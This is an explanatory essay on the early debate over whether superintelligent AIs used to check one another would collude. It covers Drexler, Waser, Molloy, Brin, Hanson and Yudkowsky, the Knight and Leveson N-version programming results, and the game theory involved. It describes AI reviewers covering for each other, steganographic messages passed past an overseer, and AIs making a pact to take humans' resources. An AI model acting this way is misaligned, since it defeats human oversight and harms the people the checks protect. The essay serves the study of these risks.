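# Would Superintelligent AIs Check Each Other or Collude? An Early Worry and Its Later History

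## What it means for AIs to check each other or collude

One proposal for keeping advanced AI systems safe is to have several of them examine one another's work and report any problems they find. The proposal addresses the difficulty of checking the work of a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. If such a system designs a vaccine or rewrites a power grid's control software, there may be no human expert who can tell whether the result is sound. People could then ask a second system of similar ability to judge the work. The check fails if the second system colludes with the first, for example by hiding flaws it finds.

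The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed an arrangement of this kind in 1986. In a 2003 letter, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite view, that such AIs would make a deal among themselves and leave humans out of it. The dispute depends on a few terms that writers have used loosely.

### Checks, collusion and singletons

One AI checks another when it detects, reports or blocks the other's errors or misconduct. For example, one system might write a program while another reads it for hidden flaws. Some proposals also limit the systems to answering questions, and an AI limited in this way is called an oracle. An oracle takes no action of its own, but people act on its answers, so a false answer that a second oracle confirms can still do harm.

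Collusion is cooperation between AIs that defeats the purpose for which humans set them to work separately or against each other. Two AIs that pool their evidence to find a bug are cooperating without colluding, but they would be colluding if they agreed to overlook each other's bugs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, "unwanted cooperation between AI systems", and notes that it is far from the ordinary one. Economists and lawyers have no single definition of collusion, but they usually mean secretive cooperation at a third party's expense, as when firms fix prices. They also tend to assume that the parties have reason to compete and gain by cooperating instead. AIs might have no such rivalry, since two systems could want the same thing, including something their makers do not want.

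Intention is another difficulty, since it is hard to say that a simple trading algorithm intends anything. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses an earlier definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, under which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues wanted to avoid requiring intention, but the 2026 paper argues that their definition still requires it. Intention matters less to someone relying on a check than it would in a courtroom, because a reviewer that reliably passes bad work has failed whether or not it meant to. But intention matters a good deal when choosing a remedy.

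At its largest, cooperation between AIs could produce a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government could be a singleton, and so could one superintelligent machine. Bostrom allowed that many separate agents might also form one by converging on the same values, or by adopting a moral code that tells its followers to favour others who follow it. A group of AIs that started as rivals and reached a lasting agreement could therefore become a singleton.

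Bostrom did not think singletons were bad in themselves, and he listed arms races among the problems a singleton could solve. But he worried that a bad singleton would go unchecked. In a divided world, when one state goes wrong, others can overtake it, intervene, or take in the people who leave. A singleton has no effective rival to do these things. Most collusion between AIs would fall far short of creating a singleton. For example, two AIs could defeat a check by approving each other's faulty code, without taking over anything.

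### Agreement, parallel behaviour and shared error

Suppose an AI reviews another AI's flawed design and approves it. The two may have agreed to this, they may have become lenient toward each other without communicating, or the reviewer may have missed the flaw. Discussions of AI collusion often fail to distinguish these cases, though a measure that prevents one can fail to prevent the others.

To reach an explicit agreement, AIs must communicate about what each will do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents (systems that act with some autonomy), rates this as the easiest kind of collusion to detect, since an overseer can monitor the channel. It warns that if developers train agents to avoid setting off the monitor, the agents have a reason to communicate less visibly. One way is steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking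 text. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one language model had to pass a secret to another while an equally capable overseer watched. GPT-4, a model from 2023, succeeded undetected 26% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18% of the time, without special training in hiding messages. The researchers assigned the task, so the result measures the models' ability to hide messages and doesn't show whether AIs would choose to.

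Economists call cooperation without communication tacit collusion. Each party watches what the other does, learns that aggressive competition is unprofitable, and competes less. The usual example comes from German petrol stations, many of which began to use price-setting algorithms in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose afterwards where a few stations competed, though the algorithms had no way to communicate with each other. Reports of the size of the effect differ. Hammond and colleagues give a 28% rise in markets with two competitors, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives roughly 36% for markets with two or three. These programs were simple by the standards of current AI, and the rise in margins can be explained without assuming that they planned it.

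Unlike most petrol stations, AIs may be copies of one another, which gives them another way to cooperate without communicating. A copy can reason that its counterpart will probably make the same choice, so that if it is lenient, the other will be too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. Philosophers usually discuss it under the name of evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. This reasoning requires no messages or history of past dealings, so cutting off communication between two copies would not prevent it.

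In shared error, two AIs make the same mistakes without cooperating. They may have the same blind spots if they learned from much the same data by much the same method. Engineers speak of correlated failure when several components fail together more often than independent failures would. Suppose that an author AI lets a dangerous flaw into one design in ten, and that a reviewer AI misses one flaw in ten. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the author's flaws, one design in a hundred goes out with an undetected flaw. If the reviewer misses exactly the flaws that the author makes, the figure stays at one in ten, and the review only makes people more confident in the designs.

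Hammond and colleagues note that two systems' decisions can become correlated through communication or through a common cause, such as a shared process that produced both systems. A long record of matching verdicts is therefore not enough to tell which is responsible. Monitoring the systems' communication addresses explicit agreement. Building the reviewer from different data addresses shared error and weakens reasoning based on the systems' similarity, but it does not stop two quite different systems from making a bargain they both find worthwhile. Whether they would make one depends on their incentives, which most writers have analyzed using a single game.

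### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it in 1950 while working on game theory at the RAND Corporation, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which two bank robbers sit in separate cells. A prosecutor tells each of them that if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge.

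The same structure can describe two AIs, A and B, that review each other's work. Suppose each has done something its makers would object to, and each knows what the other did. Staying silent is cooperation because it helps the other AI, and reporting is defection. The numbers in Table 1 are illustrative, and higher is better.

Table 1. Payoffs to two AIs that review each other (A's payoff first, then B's)

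| | B stays silent (cooperates) | B reports A (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent (cooperates)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A reports B (defects)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 3 for silence and 5 for reporting. If B reports, A gets 0 for silence and 1 for reporting. A does better by reporting in either case, and so does B. So both report and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had stayed silent. Only the order of the payoffs matters to this argument. Game theorists write it as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (5), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

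Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma gives the prosecutor two convictions, though readers who know the game from economics or ethics usually regard it as the bad result because both players would prefer to escape it. Designers who set AIs to check each other are in the prosecutor's position. They want both AIs to report, provided the reports are true, so that both faults come to light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the literature on the dilemma looks for conditions under which players would or should cooperate. For the designer of a check, each of those conditions is a way the check might fail.

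A binding agreement is the most direct way to reach mutual silence. Flood and Dresher assumed that their players could not make one, and the prosecutor prevents one by holding the prisoners in separate cells. If A and B could each commit to silence on condition that the other did the same, they could both stay silent without fear of betrayal. This is why the possibility of source-code inspection, in which one AI reads another's program to predict what it will do, has been so prominent in the argument.

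Repetition can also lead to cooperation. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. Commenting on a draft of their report, John Nash pointed out that the result did not show what would be rational in a single round. He added that a game with no fixed end has an equilibrium in which each player cooperates until the other defects, then never cooperates again. Two AIs that review each other's work every day are in a situation closer to this open-ended game than to a single round.

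Table 1 also assumes that the AIs actually pursue the payoffs it lists, and a designer cannot simply decree that they will. A company can award points for every true report, but if both systems care more about seeing a harmful project go ahead than about points, each does better by staying silent and the dilemma disappears. Hammond and colleagues call this case joint misalignment, and separate cells would not fix it.

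### Where the early argument took place

The argument about checking and collusion grew up in a small set of organisations, mailing lists and blogs, mostly in the United States.

- The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986 as his book *Engines of Creation* appeared, promoted research on molecular nanotechnology and discussion of its dangers. It treated AI as a closely related technology, and the first post on its Nanodot blog, in May 2000, announced a paper on how to build a self-modifying AI.
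- The Extropians list was a mailing list that began in 1991 for people who hoped technology would radically extend human life and ability. By January 2001 its members were debating what would happen once an AI began to improve itself.
- The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, worked on the theory of safe superintelligence. By 2013 it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.
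- SL4 was a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in the early 2000s for more technical discussion of the same subjects.
- Overcoming Bias, a blog that began in 2006, carried posts by both Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Their exchange of late 2008 on how fast AI might advance later became a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).
- LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky launched in 2009, took over much of the discussion.

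Yudkowsky's name recurs in most of these entries. The early debate had few participants, and many of them read each other daily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. But they did not all think alike. In the 2008 exchange, Hanson doubted that one small team or one AI would suddenly pull ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky listed "compacts" among the factors that would affect how unequal the competitors ended up, because those able to make and keep binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky venture would end up less unequal.

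### *Colossus*

The idea that rival machines might join forces is older than any of these forums. In *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist D. F. Jones, the scientist Charles Forbin builds a computer to run the defences of the western world, and the Soviet Union turns out to have a counterpart, Guardian. According to EBSCO's plot summary, the two link themselves into one "supermachine" although Forbin's team tries to stop them. Joseph Sargent directed the film version, which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* dates to 1969, but it opened in New York on 4 May 1970, according to TCM's *The Forbin Project*.

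In the film, both governments consent to the link after taking precautions to protect their secrets. The machines begin with the multiplication table and within hours are exchanging mathematics that no human can follow. When the American president and the Soviet premier cut the connection, Colossus launches a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires back. The leaders restore the link, but too late to save a Soviet town, and by the end of the film the two computers have become a single entity in charge of the world. *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a humorous essay from 2007, points out that Guardian has a decentralised design and Colossus a centralised one, and that the difference hardly slows them down. This detail bears on later proposals to keep AIs apart by building them differently.

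At least some people in the later debate knew the film. On 25 January 2001, Jim Fehlinger told the Extropians list in *Colossus and the Singularity* (2001) that the film anticipated the list's own scenarios of runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that evening in *Re: Colossus and the Singularity* (2001) that all three members of the Singularity Institute's board had recently watched it. He complained that Forbin builds a huge self-improving machine and is then shocked when it improves itself, but he drew no conclusions from its alliance with Guardian. Fehlinger also treated the alliance as a side issue, because he thought the film implied that either computer would have got out of control alone. Yudkowsky therefore knew the story two years before his 2003 letter, but nothing in the exchange suggests that his argument about collusion came from it.

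## The case for using AIs to check AIs

A second AI could be useful because the first might make mistakes or want something its makers do not. Drexler's 1986 argument drew on how engineers guard against faulty parts, so it mostly concerns mistakes. So does a proposal Mark Waser sent to the SL4 list in 2004, about a well-meaning AI that errs. J. R. Molloy on the Extropians list, Robin Hanson and the novelist David Brin said more about AIs that might turn on people or not care about them.

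### Drexler's argument from reliable machines

Most of *Engines of Creation* concerns molecular nanotechnology, but its eleventh chapter, "Engines of Destruction", also deals with AI. Drexler thought that advanced AI systems might gain enough knowledge and power to displace humanity, and he wanted ways to make them "law-abiding citizens". He also worried that a state with capable robots would no longer need its people as workers, and that a totalitarian state might then get rid of them. Safety would depend partly on institutions and partly on whether anyone could build trustworthy machines.

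In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his book, Drexler (2006) calls a thing reliable when people can count on it to work as designed. A system can be much more reliable than its parts if it has spares, an approach engineers call redundancy. One of his examples is a computer from Stratus Computer Inc. that used four processors, in two pairs, to do the work of one. The machine continually checked each pair for internal consistency, and if one pair failed, the other carried on while someone replaced the failed pair.

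Spares of the same design can all fail for the same reason, so Drexler also recommended design diversity, meaning spares that work in different ways. To make transport between two islands reliable, engineers should build two bridges of different designs, well apart, and add a tunnel, a ferry and a pair of airports, rather than just hang more cables on one bridge. For software, he cited researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had several programmers solve the same problem independently and then let the finished programs vote on each answer. If one program had a bug, the others would outvote it. This method is called N-version programming, where N is the number of programs.

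Drexler then applied the idea to minds. He expected an advanced AI to consist of many simpler parts, some of which would make shaky guesses while others threw out the bad ones. Parts that rejected actions on ethical grounds would act as a conscience. He took a related idea from William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt of MIT, who suggested that AI researchers model their programs on the scientific community, with its competing proposers, supporters and critics. More proposers make good ideas more common, and more critics make bad ideas less likely to survive. He also thought machines able to think a million times faster than people would have more time for second thoughts. He expected intelligent machines to "check and balance one another" and concluded that people could make AI systems trustworthy, "at least by human standards".

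The chapter also proposed a market of programs called an Agora, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Independent programs would sell services to each other. For example, some could suggest a change to a design and others could analyse it. Most would be narrow specialists. Many people would write them, and they would run on many machines, so no single group could easily seize the whole system. This would protect against human abuse as well as software errors.

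The comparison with science is helpful but incomplete. Scientists have reasons to criticise each other, since a researcher can build a reputation by finding a rival's error. A critic inside an AI has only the motives its designers gave it. The Agora supplies a motive, because a program that sells poor analysis should lose customers, but this works only if the customers eventually find out that the analysis was poor. If the designer and the analyst are both superintelligent, the human customers might never find out. Drexler did not return until much later to the question of what would stop such critics from conspiring.

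### The bridge calculation

Drexler illustrated redundancy with a suspension bridge. Each cable breaks about once a year at an unpredictable time, so it has a 1-in-365 chance of breaking on any given day. Repair crews replace a broken cable within a day. The bridge needs five working cables to stay up. If it has only five, it falls the first time one breaks. If it has six, it falls only when two break on the same day.

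Drexler's book says that a bridge with six cables would last about ten years and one with ten cables more than ten million years. Both figures are too low, so they understate how much redundancy helps. A note in the book's web edition acknowledges a problem with the arithmetic, though the 2006 edition repeats the figures. The six-cable bridge collapses if two cables break on the same day. There are 15 possible pairs, and the chance that both cables in a pair break on a given day is (1/365)², so the daily chance of collapse is about 1 in 8,900 and the expected life is about 24 years. The ten-cable bridge collapses if six cables break on the same day. There are 210 possible sets of six, so the daily chance of collapse is about 210 × (1/365)⁶ and the expected life is about 31 billion years.

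These figures assume that the cables break independently. Suppose an event that breaks every cable at once, such as an earthquake, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day. On average it will happen after 10,000 days, or a little over 27 years, and adding cables cannot raise the bridge's expected life above that.

Table 2. Expected life of a bridge that needs five cables

| Cables | Drexler's figure | Independent breaks only | With a common cause (1 in 10,000 a day) |
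|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none given | 73 days | 73 days |
| 6 | about 10 years | 24 years | 13 years |
| 7 | none given | 3,800 years | 27 years |
| 10 | over 10 million years | 31 billion years | 27 years |
| 15 | over 10,000 times the age of the Earth | about 7 trillion times the age of the Earth | 27 years |

In the last column, the seventh cable is the last one worth buying. After that, the bridge's owner would do better to spend the money on earthquake protection, since halving the chance of an earthquake would double the bridge's expected life. Drexler wrote that redundancy works best when the parts are truly independent, and that a dozen spares with the same fatal design error would be useless. But his figures don't include any common cause of failure, so they don't show how quickly even a small one becomes the main risk as cables are added.

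AI reviewers have the same problem. Suppose each reviewer misses one flaw in ten, and a flaw gets through only if every reviewer misses it. Ten independent reviewers would let through one flaw in ten billion. But if one flaw in a thousand is of a kind that none of them can recognise, at least one in a thousand will get through however many reviewers there are, and adding more after the fourth barely helps.

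Collusion, like an earthquake, is a common cause that can make several safeguards fail together, but it is worse because it isn't random. Colluding reviewers could catch every ordinary bug and pass only the few flaws they wanted to. Their record on ordinary work would look excellent, and nobody could use it to estimate how likely they were to fail together when it mattered.

### Do independent programs fail independently?

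The UCLA method that Drexler cited assumes that programmers who work separately will make different mistakes. If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984. Their journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, was published in 1986, the same year as *Engines of Creation*.

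John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, had students at the two universities write 27 programs from one specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

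Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. At least three programs failed on 704 of these inputs, and eight failed on two of them. Knight and Leveson's test statistic for independence was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

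About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes gives the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This oversight made one program fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did.

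Using students from two universities did not prevent shared faults, which involved programs from both. Experience did not reliably prevent them either. The student with the most experience of real-time programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. One explanation Knight and Leveson offered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places without any contact. Another is that compilers and tests tend to catch unusual slips but miss common misconceptions.

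Knight and Leveson had tested only one application, with programs of between 327 and 1,004 lines, and they did not know whether the result would extend to others. They claimed that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations that assume independence predict, not that it fails to work. Even so, they advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

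Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programs were written through a casual classroom process and that disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed to a later study led by NASA, in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs by a method close to the one UCLA now recommended, and the programs' failures were still not independent. In the reply, Knight and Leveson compare the failure rates of single programs with those of groups of three, where a group fails if at least two of its programs fail.

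Table 3. Average failures per 100,000 inputs in three experiments

| Experiment | Programs | Test inputs | One program | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 70 | 4 |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 600 | 20 |
| Kelly (UCLA) | 18 | 100 | 27,000 | 20,000 |

Voting still helped, reducing the average failure rate by a factor of about 17 in Knight and Leveson's experiment and 30 in the NASA study. But if the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, three programs voting together would have failed about 0.1 times per 100,000 inputs, not 4. In Kelly's experiment voting achieved very little, though Knight and Leveson allowed that he may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs. So Drexler was right that diversity makes a system safer, but diversity of this kind did not produce the "exponential explosion of safety" he expected.

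The reply also reports that two programs often failed on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated and sat in quite different parts of the code. Anyone choosing diverse AI reviewers therefore has to measure whether they fail on the same cases, because confirming that their designs differ is not enough. Even this measurement has a limit. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, both of NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely high levels of reliability that life-critical systems need. Showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion trials would take billions of trials.

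Some systems treat disagreement as an alarm instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which used two different programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay and the crew relied on backup procedures. Swedish railways used a similar arrangement around Gothenburg, where a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Nobody has to decide which program is right, but this approach requires a safe way to stop, and it can't detect a mistake that both programs make. There is usually a safe way to stop when an AI designs drugs, because people can decline to make the drug, but there may not be one when an AI is already running a power grid.

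Cost used to limit these methods, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, language models have made code so cheap that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. Programs written by a single model probably have more in common than programs written by 27 students, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be more independent.

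### Waser's four Friendly AIs

In May 2004 Mark Waser proposed a vote among AIs. Members of the SL4 list used the term Friendly AI for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. In his message, as quoted in Yudkowsky's reply, Waser imagines a Friendly AI that thinks of an improvement to its own goals. The AI tests the change, finds nothing wrong and adopts it. Circumstances then change unexpectedly, and the improvement would now be catastrophic for the human race.

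In Waser's scenario, three other Friendly AIs are in close contact with the first and have not made the same change. They judge the situation correctly and outvote the first AI, which is "still mostly Friendly and merely mistaken" and then reverses the change. He argued that a single AI would be a single point of failure, that good engineering often calls for redundancy, that common sense favours checks and balances, and that human societies have done better when they allowed differences of opinion.

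This proposal addresses honest error. The mistaken AI tells the others what it has done and accepts the result of the vote. An AI that wanted to keep its new goals would have no reason to do either. Yudkowsky replied that several AIs, like a single AI, will treat people humanely only if they value people for their own sake.

Even when an AI's error is honest, the proposal depends on how the four AIs share ideas. The other three can correct a mistaken improvement because they have not adopted it, but AIs in close contact would pass on an improvement that had tested well. If two of the four adopted it, the vote would be tied. If three adopted it, they would outvote the one AI that was still right, and the vote would make matters worse. Knight and Leveson's students had to work apart for the same reason. Waser's AIs would need enough contact to notice one another's errors, but not so much that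 they made the same changes to themselves.

Waser also anticipated the objection that several AIs in close communication are really one AI with internal divisions. He answered that one AI with strong enough divisions should count as several, and that if the divisions were too weak, designers should add more. On this view, how far one part's mistake can spread matters more than the number of separate machines. This is close to Drexler's picture of a mind whose parts criticise each other.

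### Police, rivals and law

A vote can't restrain an AI that ignores the result. Molloy's proposal, made almost four years before Waser's, included force. Eugene Leitl had asked on the Extropians list how anyone could supervise a billion AIs and guarantee that none would become hostile. Molloy, in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000), suggested setting aside a few million of the AIs to supervise the rest. Some would be police, some psychologists, and a few executioners. Only the above-average supervisors would reproduce, and the best line would go on to govern the whole population.

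Molloy expected the process to begin with AIs about as intelligent as dogs, which he did not think would be very dangerous. He thought trainers could correct the AIs' behaviour as they grew more intelligent. He compared building a single human-level AI to spending all of a nation's resources on educating one person, and he thought having many AIs would be safer. Leitl found these expectations so unreasonable that they made him more worried about breeding AIs. He thought that with so many teams working on the problem, one would eventually succeed, and the result would probably be irreversible.

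Molloy's plan at least deals with hostile AIs, but it depends on measuring how well the supervisors perform. Supervisors judged by how many offenders they catch can do well by accusing the innocent, while those judged by the absence of reported trouble can do well by reporting nothing. People could avoid both problems by checking the supervisors' work themselves, but Molloy introduced the supervisors because people could not watch a billion AIs. If more AIs were added to rate the supervisors, someone would still have to measure how well the raters perform.

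His reasons for optimism are also reasons for worry. He wrote that the most intelligent animals are generally the most cooperative, and that a large number of superintelligent AIs would quickly work out how to create a stable and prosperous community of their own. But AIs that cooperate easily with the AIs they police are a poor check on them, and a community can be stable and prosperous for AIs without having any place for people.

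David Brin's principle of reciprocal accountability relies on rivalry rather than a special class of police. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he argued that cameras and databases would spread regardless of the law, and that the best protection for ordinary people was the power to watch those who watched them. He thinks people are bad at seeing their own faults but good at seeing those of their competitors. Markets, courts, science and democratic elections all make use of this. Brin later extended the principle to AI, most prominently in a 2023 essay for *Wired*, where he proposed that AIs should be distinct individuals with verifiable identities and incentives to expose one another's misconduct. He has compared the situation to facing a clever and hostile lawyer, whom few people can beat without hiring a lawyer of their own.

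Brin's argument concerns AIs that are dangerous on purpose. It doesn't require any of them to be good, only that they be rivals and gain by informing on each other. Lawyers meet both conditions partly because a court decides their cases and a professional body can end a dishonest lawyer's career. The final judges in both institutions understand the law about as well as the lawyers do. People judging a dispute between two superintelligent AIs would lack this advantage. They could still learn a good deal if one AI pointed to evidence anyone could check, such as a hidden copy of a program or an undeclared bank account, but they would learn less from a dispute about whether a new kind of reactor was safe.

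Hanson asked for less than this in his 2009 post "Prefer Law To Values". He thought it more important that machines obey the law than that they share human values, as many people working on AI safety hoped they would. Foresight Institute's *Overcoming Bias : Prefer Law To Values* reproduces his central comparison, with choosing a country to retire to. Retired people do not expect to contribute many skills, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson argued that everyone will be like a retired foreigner when robots are far more capable than people. He thought that in a vast and rich world even a modest retirement income would buy a comfortable place, if not a central one.

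His retirees are safe as long as the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people. Robots with different aims need some way to settle disputes and protect what they own. If the law that does this also protects people, a robot that robs a person breaks a rule that other robots rely on, so they have their own reasons to punish it, whether or not they like people. Law is also more practical to rely on than values, because an outsider can usually tell whether someone has broken a clear rule, but it's hard to know what a much more intelligent being wants.

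Hanson's proposal therefore concerns AIs that don't care about people. He said little about honest error, though a law that made AIs pay for the damage they caused would give them a reason to be careful. For Drexler's critics or Molloy's police, close cooperation between the AIs is a warning sign. Hanson's robots, however, must cooperate to uphold the law, and people are in danger only if the robots agree on a law that leaves people out. Many human legal systems have left some people out in this way. They protected citizens' property from other citizens but let citizens take land from foreigners or native peoples, and the citizens' own property did not become noticeably less secure as a result.

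## The case that AIs would make a deal and leave humans out

Hanson's retirees are safe only if the robots settle on a law that also covers people. Six years before Hanson's post, Yudkowsky had argued that AIs with no concern for people would not settle on such a law. He made the argument in a private letter to Drexler on 9 May 2003, and posted the letter to SL4 on 30 May 2004 after Waser pressed him to say why he rejected a vote among several AIs. Drexler wrote an endorsement printed at the front of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a long proposal for giving an AI humane goals, in which he credited the Singularity Institute with starting to fill one of the largest gaps in the picture of humanity's future.

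### Paperclips, staples and fairness

Yudkowsky asked Drexler to imagine two AIs of about equal strength, one that cares only about paperclips and another only about staples. He called them "thermostat AIs", meaning that they judge outcomes by a very simple rule that gives people no weight. A war would harm both, so he expected them to treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, cooperate, and divide the solar system between them. People would lose everything, because any metal or energy they used could go to one of the AIs instead.

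Yudkowsky thought human evolution explained why people might expect AIs that need rules among themselves to settle on one law for everybody. People's ancestors lived among others who could return a favour or avenge an injury, and natural selection gave them an instinct for honour, fairness and reciprocity. People now follow this instinct whether or not it benefits them. He compared it to the taste for sugar and fat, which evolved when calories were scarce and persists where they are plentiful. Because of this instinct, people who make a law for their own benefit tend to extend it to others, though he added that some groups waited a long time for the vote.

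An AI that calculates which agreement serves its goal would have no such instinct. It would agree with the other AI on a split between paperclips and staples, and nothing in its goals would make it object to leaving out a third party. To people, two AIs with such an agreement would look much like a single AI that wanted both paperclips and staples. Yudkowsky concluded that getting N AIs to treat people humanely is "pretty much the same problem whether N=1000 or N=1", because either way someone has to build an AI that values sentient life for its own sake.

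He accepted that dividing power can make groups of people behave more fairly, but he thought this worked by drawing on decency they already had. Selfish AIs could still inform on each other, as Brin proposed, but they would make poor judges, so people would have to do the judging.

The evolutionary step is most convincing for the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind, one with a simple goal and no human habits. A system that learned most of what it knows from human writing may have picked up some human fairness too. People would have to test whether it did, and whether it would still act fairly when the stakes were high.

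### The messenger analogy

Yudkowsky also used the letter to question the intuition that several minds are safer than one. He imagined a culture that has always sent urgent messages by human runner. A runner's knees, heart or stomach may give out, and any one failure stops the message, so the culture learns never to rely on one runner. Then runners appear who can merge in pairs, each pair becoming one runner with a spare for every part. The culture still insists on sending them separately, because its rule is not to trust "one runner".

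Suppose each runner depends on k parts, and each part fails on a given trip with probability p. One runner arrives with probability (1 − p)^k. A merged pair fails only if both copies of the same part fail, so it arrives with probability (1 − p²)^k. A group of n separate runners succeeds if at least one arrives, and the probability of that is 1 − [1 − (1 − p)^k]^n. Table 4 gives the results when p is 0.1.

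Table 4. Chance that a message arrives when each part has a 10% chance of failing

| Parts per runner | One runner | Two merged | Two separate | Twelve separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 58% | 99% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 23% | 79% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 1% | 6% |

Yudkowsky was right that a merged pair can't do worse than the same two runners apart, since any set of failures that stops the merged runner would have stopped both of them. He also wrote that the merged runner is probably much more reliable than a dozen separate ones, but this is true only if the runners have many parts. With three parts each, even three separate runners (a 98% chance that at least one arrives) are more reliable than the merged pair. The pair becomes more reliable than the dozen at 19 parts, and at 50 parts it is about ten times as likely to arrive. He added that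 four merged runners might beat a thousand separate ones. At 50 parts their chances are almost equal, at 99.5% for the four merged runners and 99.4% for the thousand separate ones.

An AI surely has more than 19 parts that matter, so the arithmetic supports him if failures remain independent after merging. They might not, because a merged pair can fail from a shared cause. With 50 parts, the merged pair loses its advantage over the dozen once a part's failure also disables its spare about 55% of the time. That leaves a wide margin, though failures in some of Knight and Leveson's separately written programs were more closely linked than that.

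An AI's failure is also harder to identify than a runner's. If a knee gives out, it is clear which one is broken and the spare takes over, but nothing visibly stops working when an AI adopts a mistaken goal. The system therefore has to determine which copy is right. With only two copies, it can detect a disagreement but has no majority to settle it.

Waser's scenario, an honest mistake by one of four humane AIs, was about failures of this second kind. Yudkowsky's letter, written a year earlier, was about AIs that care only for paperclips and staples. It concluded that people need an AI with humane values, which Waser had already assumed. The remaining question between them was whether humane AIs catch more of their own mistakes if they are separate. Suppose each of the four has a 10% chance of adopting a harmful change, independently of the others. Three or more would adopt it, and outvote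 the rest, about 0.4% of the time, and the vote would tie about 5% of the time. One AI with four equally independent reviewers inside it would have the same figures.

The messenger analogy counters Waser's claim that a single AI must be a single point of failure. But it is not an argument against redundancy, since the merged runner is reliable only because it has two of everything. Waser had nearly agreed when he said that a well-partitioned AI should count as several AIs. Yudkowsky did not respond to this point, and told the list that he was too busy to explain all his reasons.

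### A bargain with numbers

Suppose there are 100 units of resources, of which the paperclip AI and the staple AI hold 45 each and humans hold 10. If the AIs fight each other, the war destroys 20 units and each has an even chance of taking the remaining 80, so each expects 40. If they make a pact to take the humans' share and split it evenly, each ends up with 50. If they leave everyone alone, each keeps 45. Each AI therefore prefers the pact to peace with humans, and prefers either to war with the other AI.

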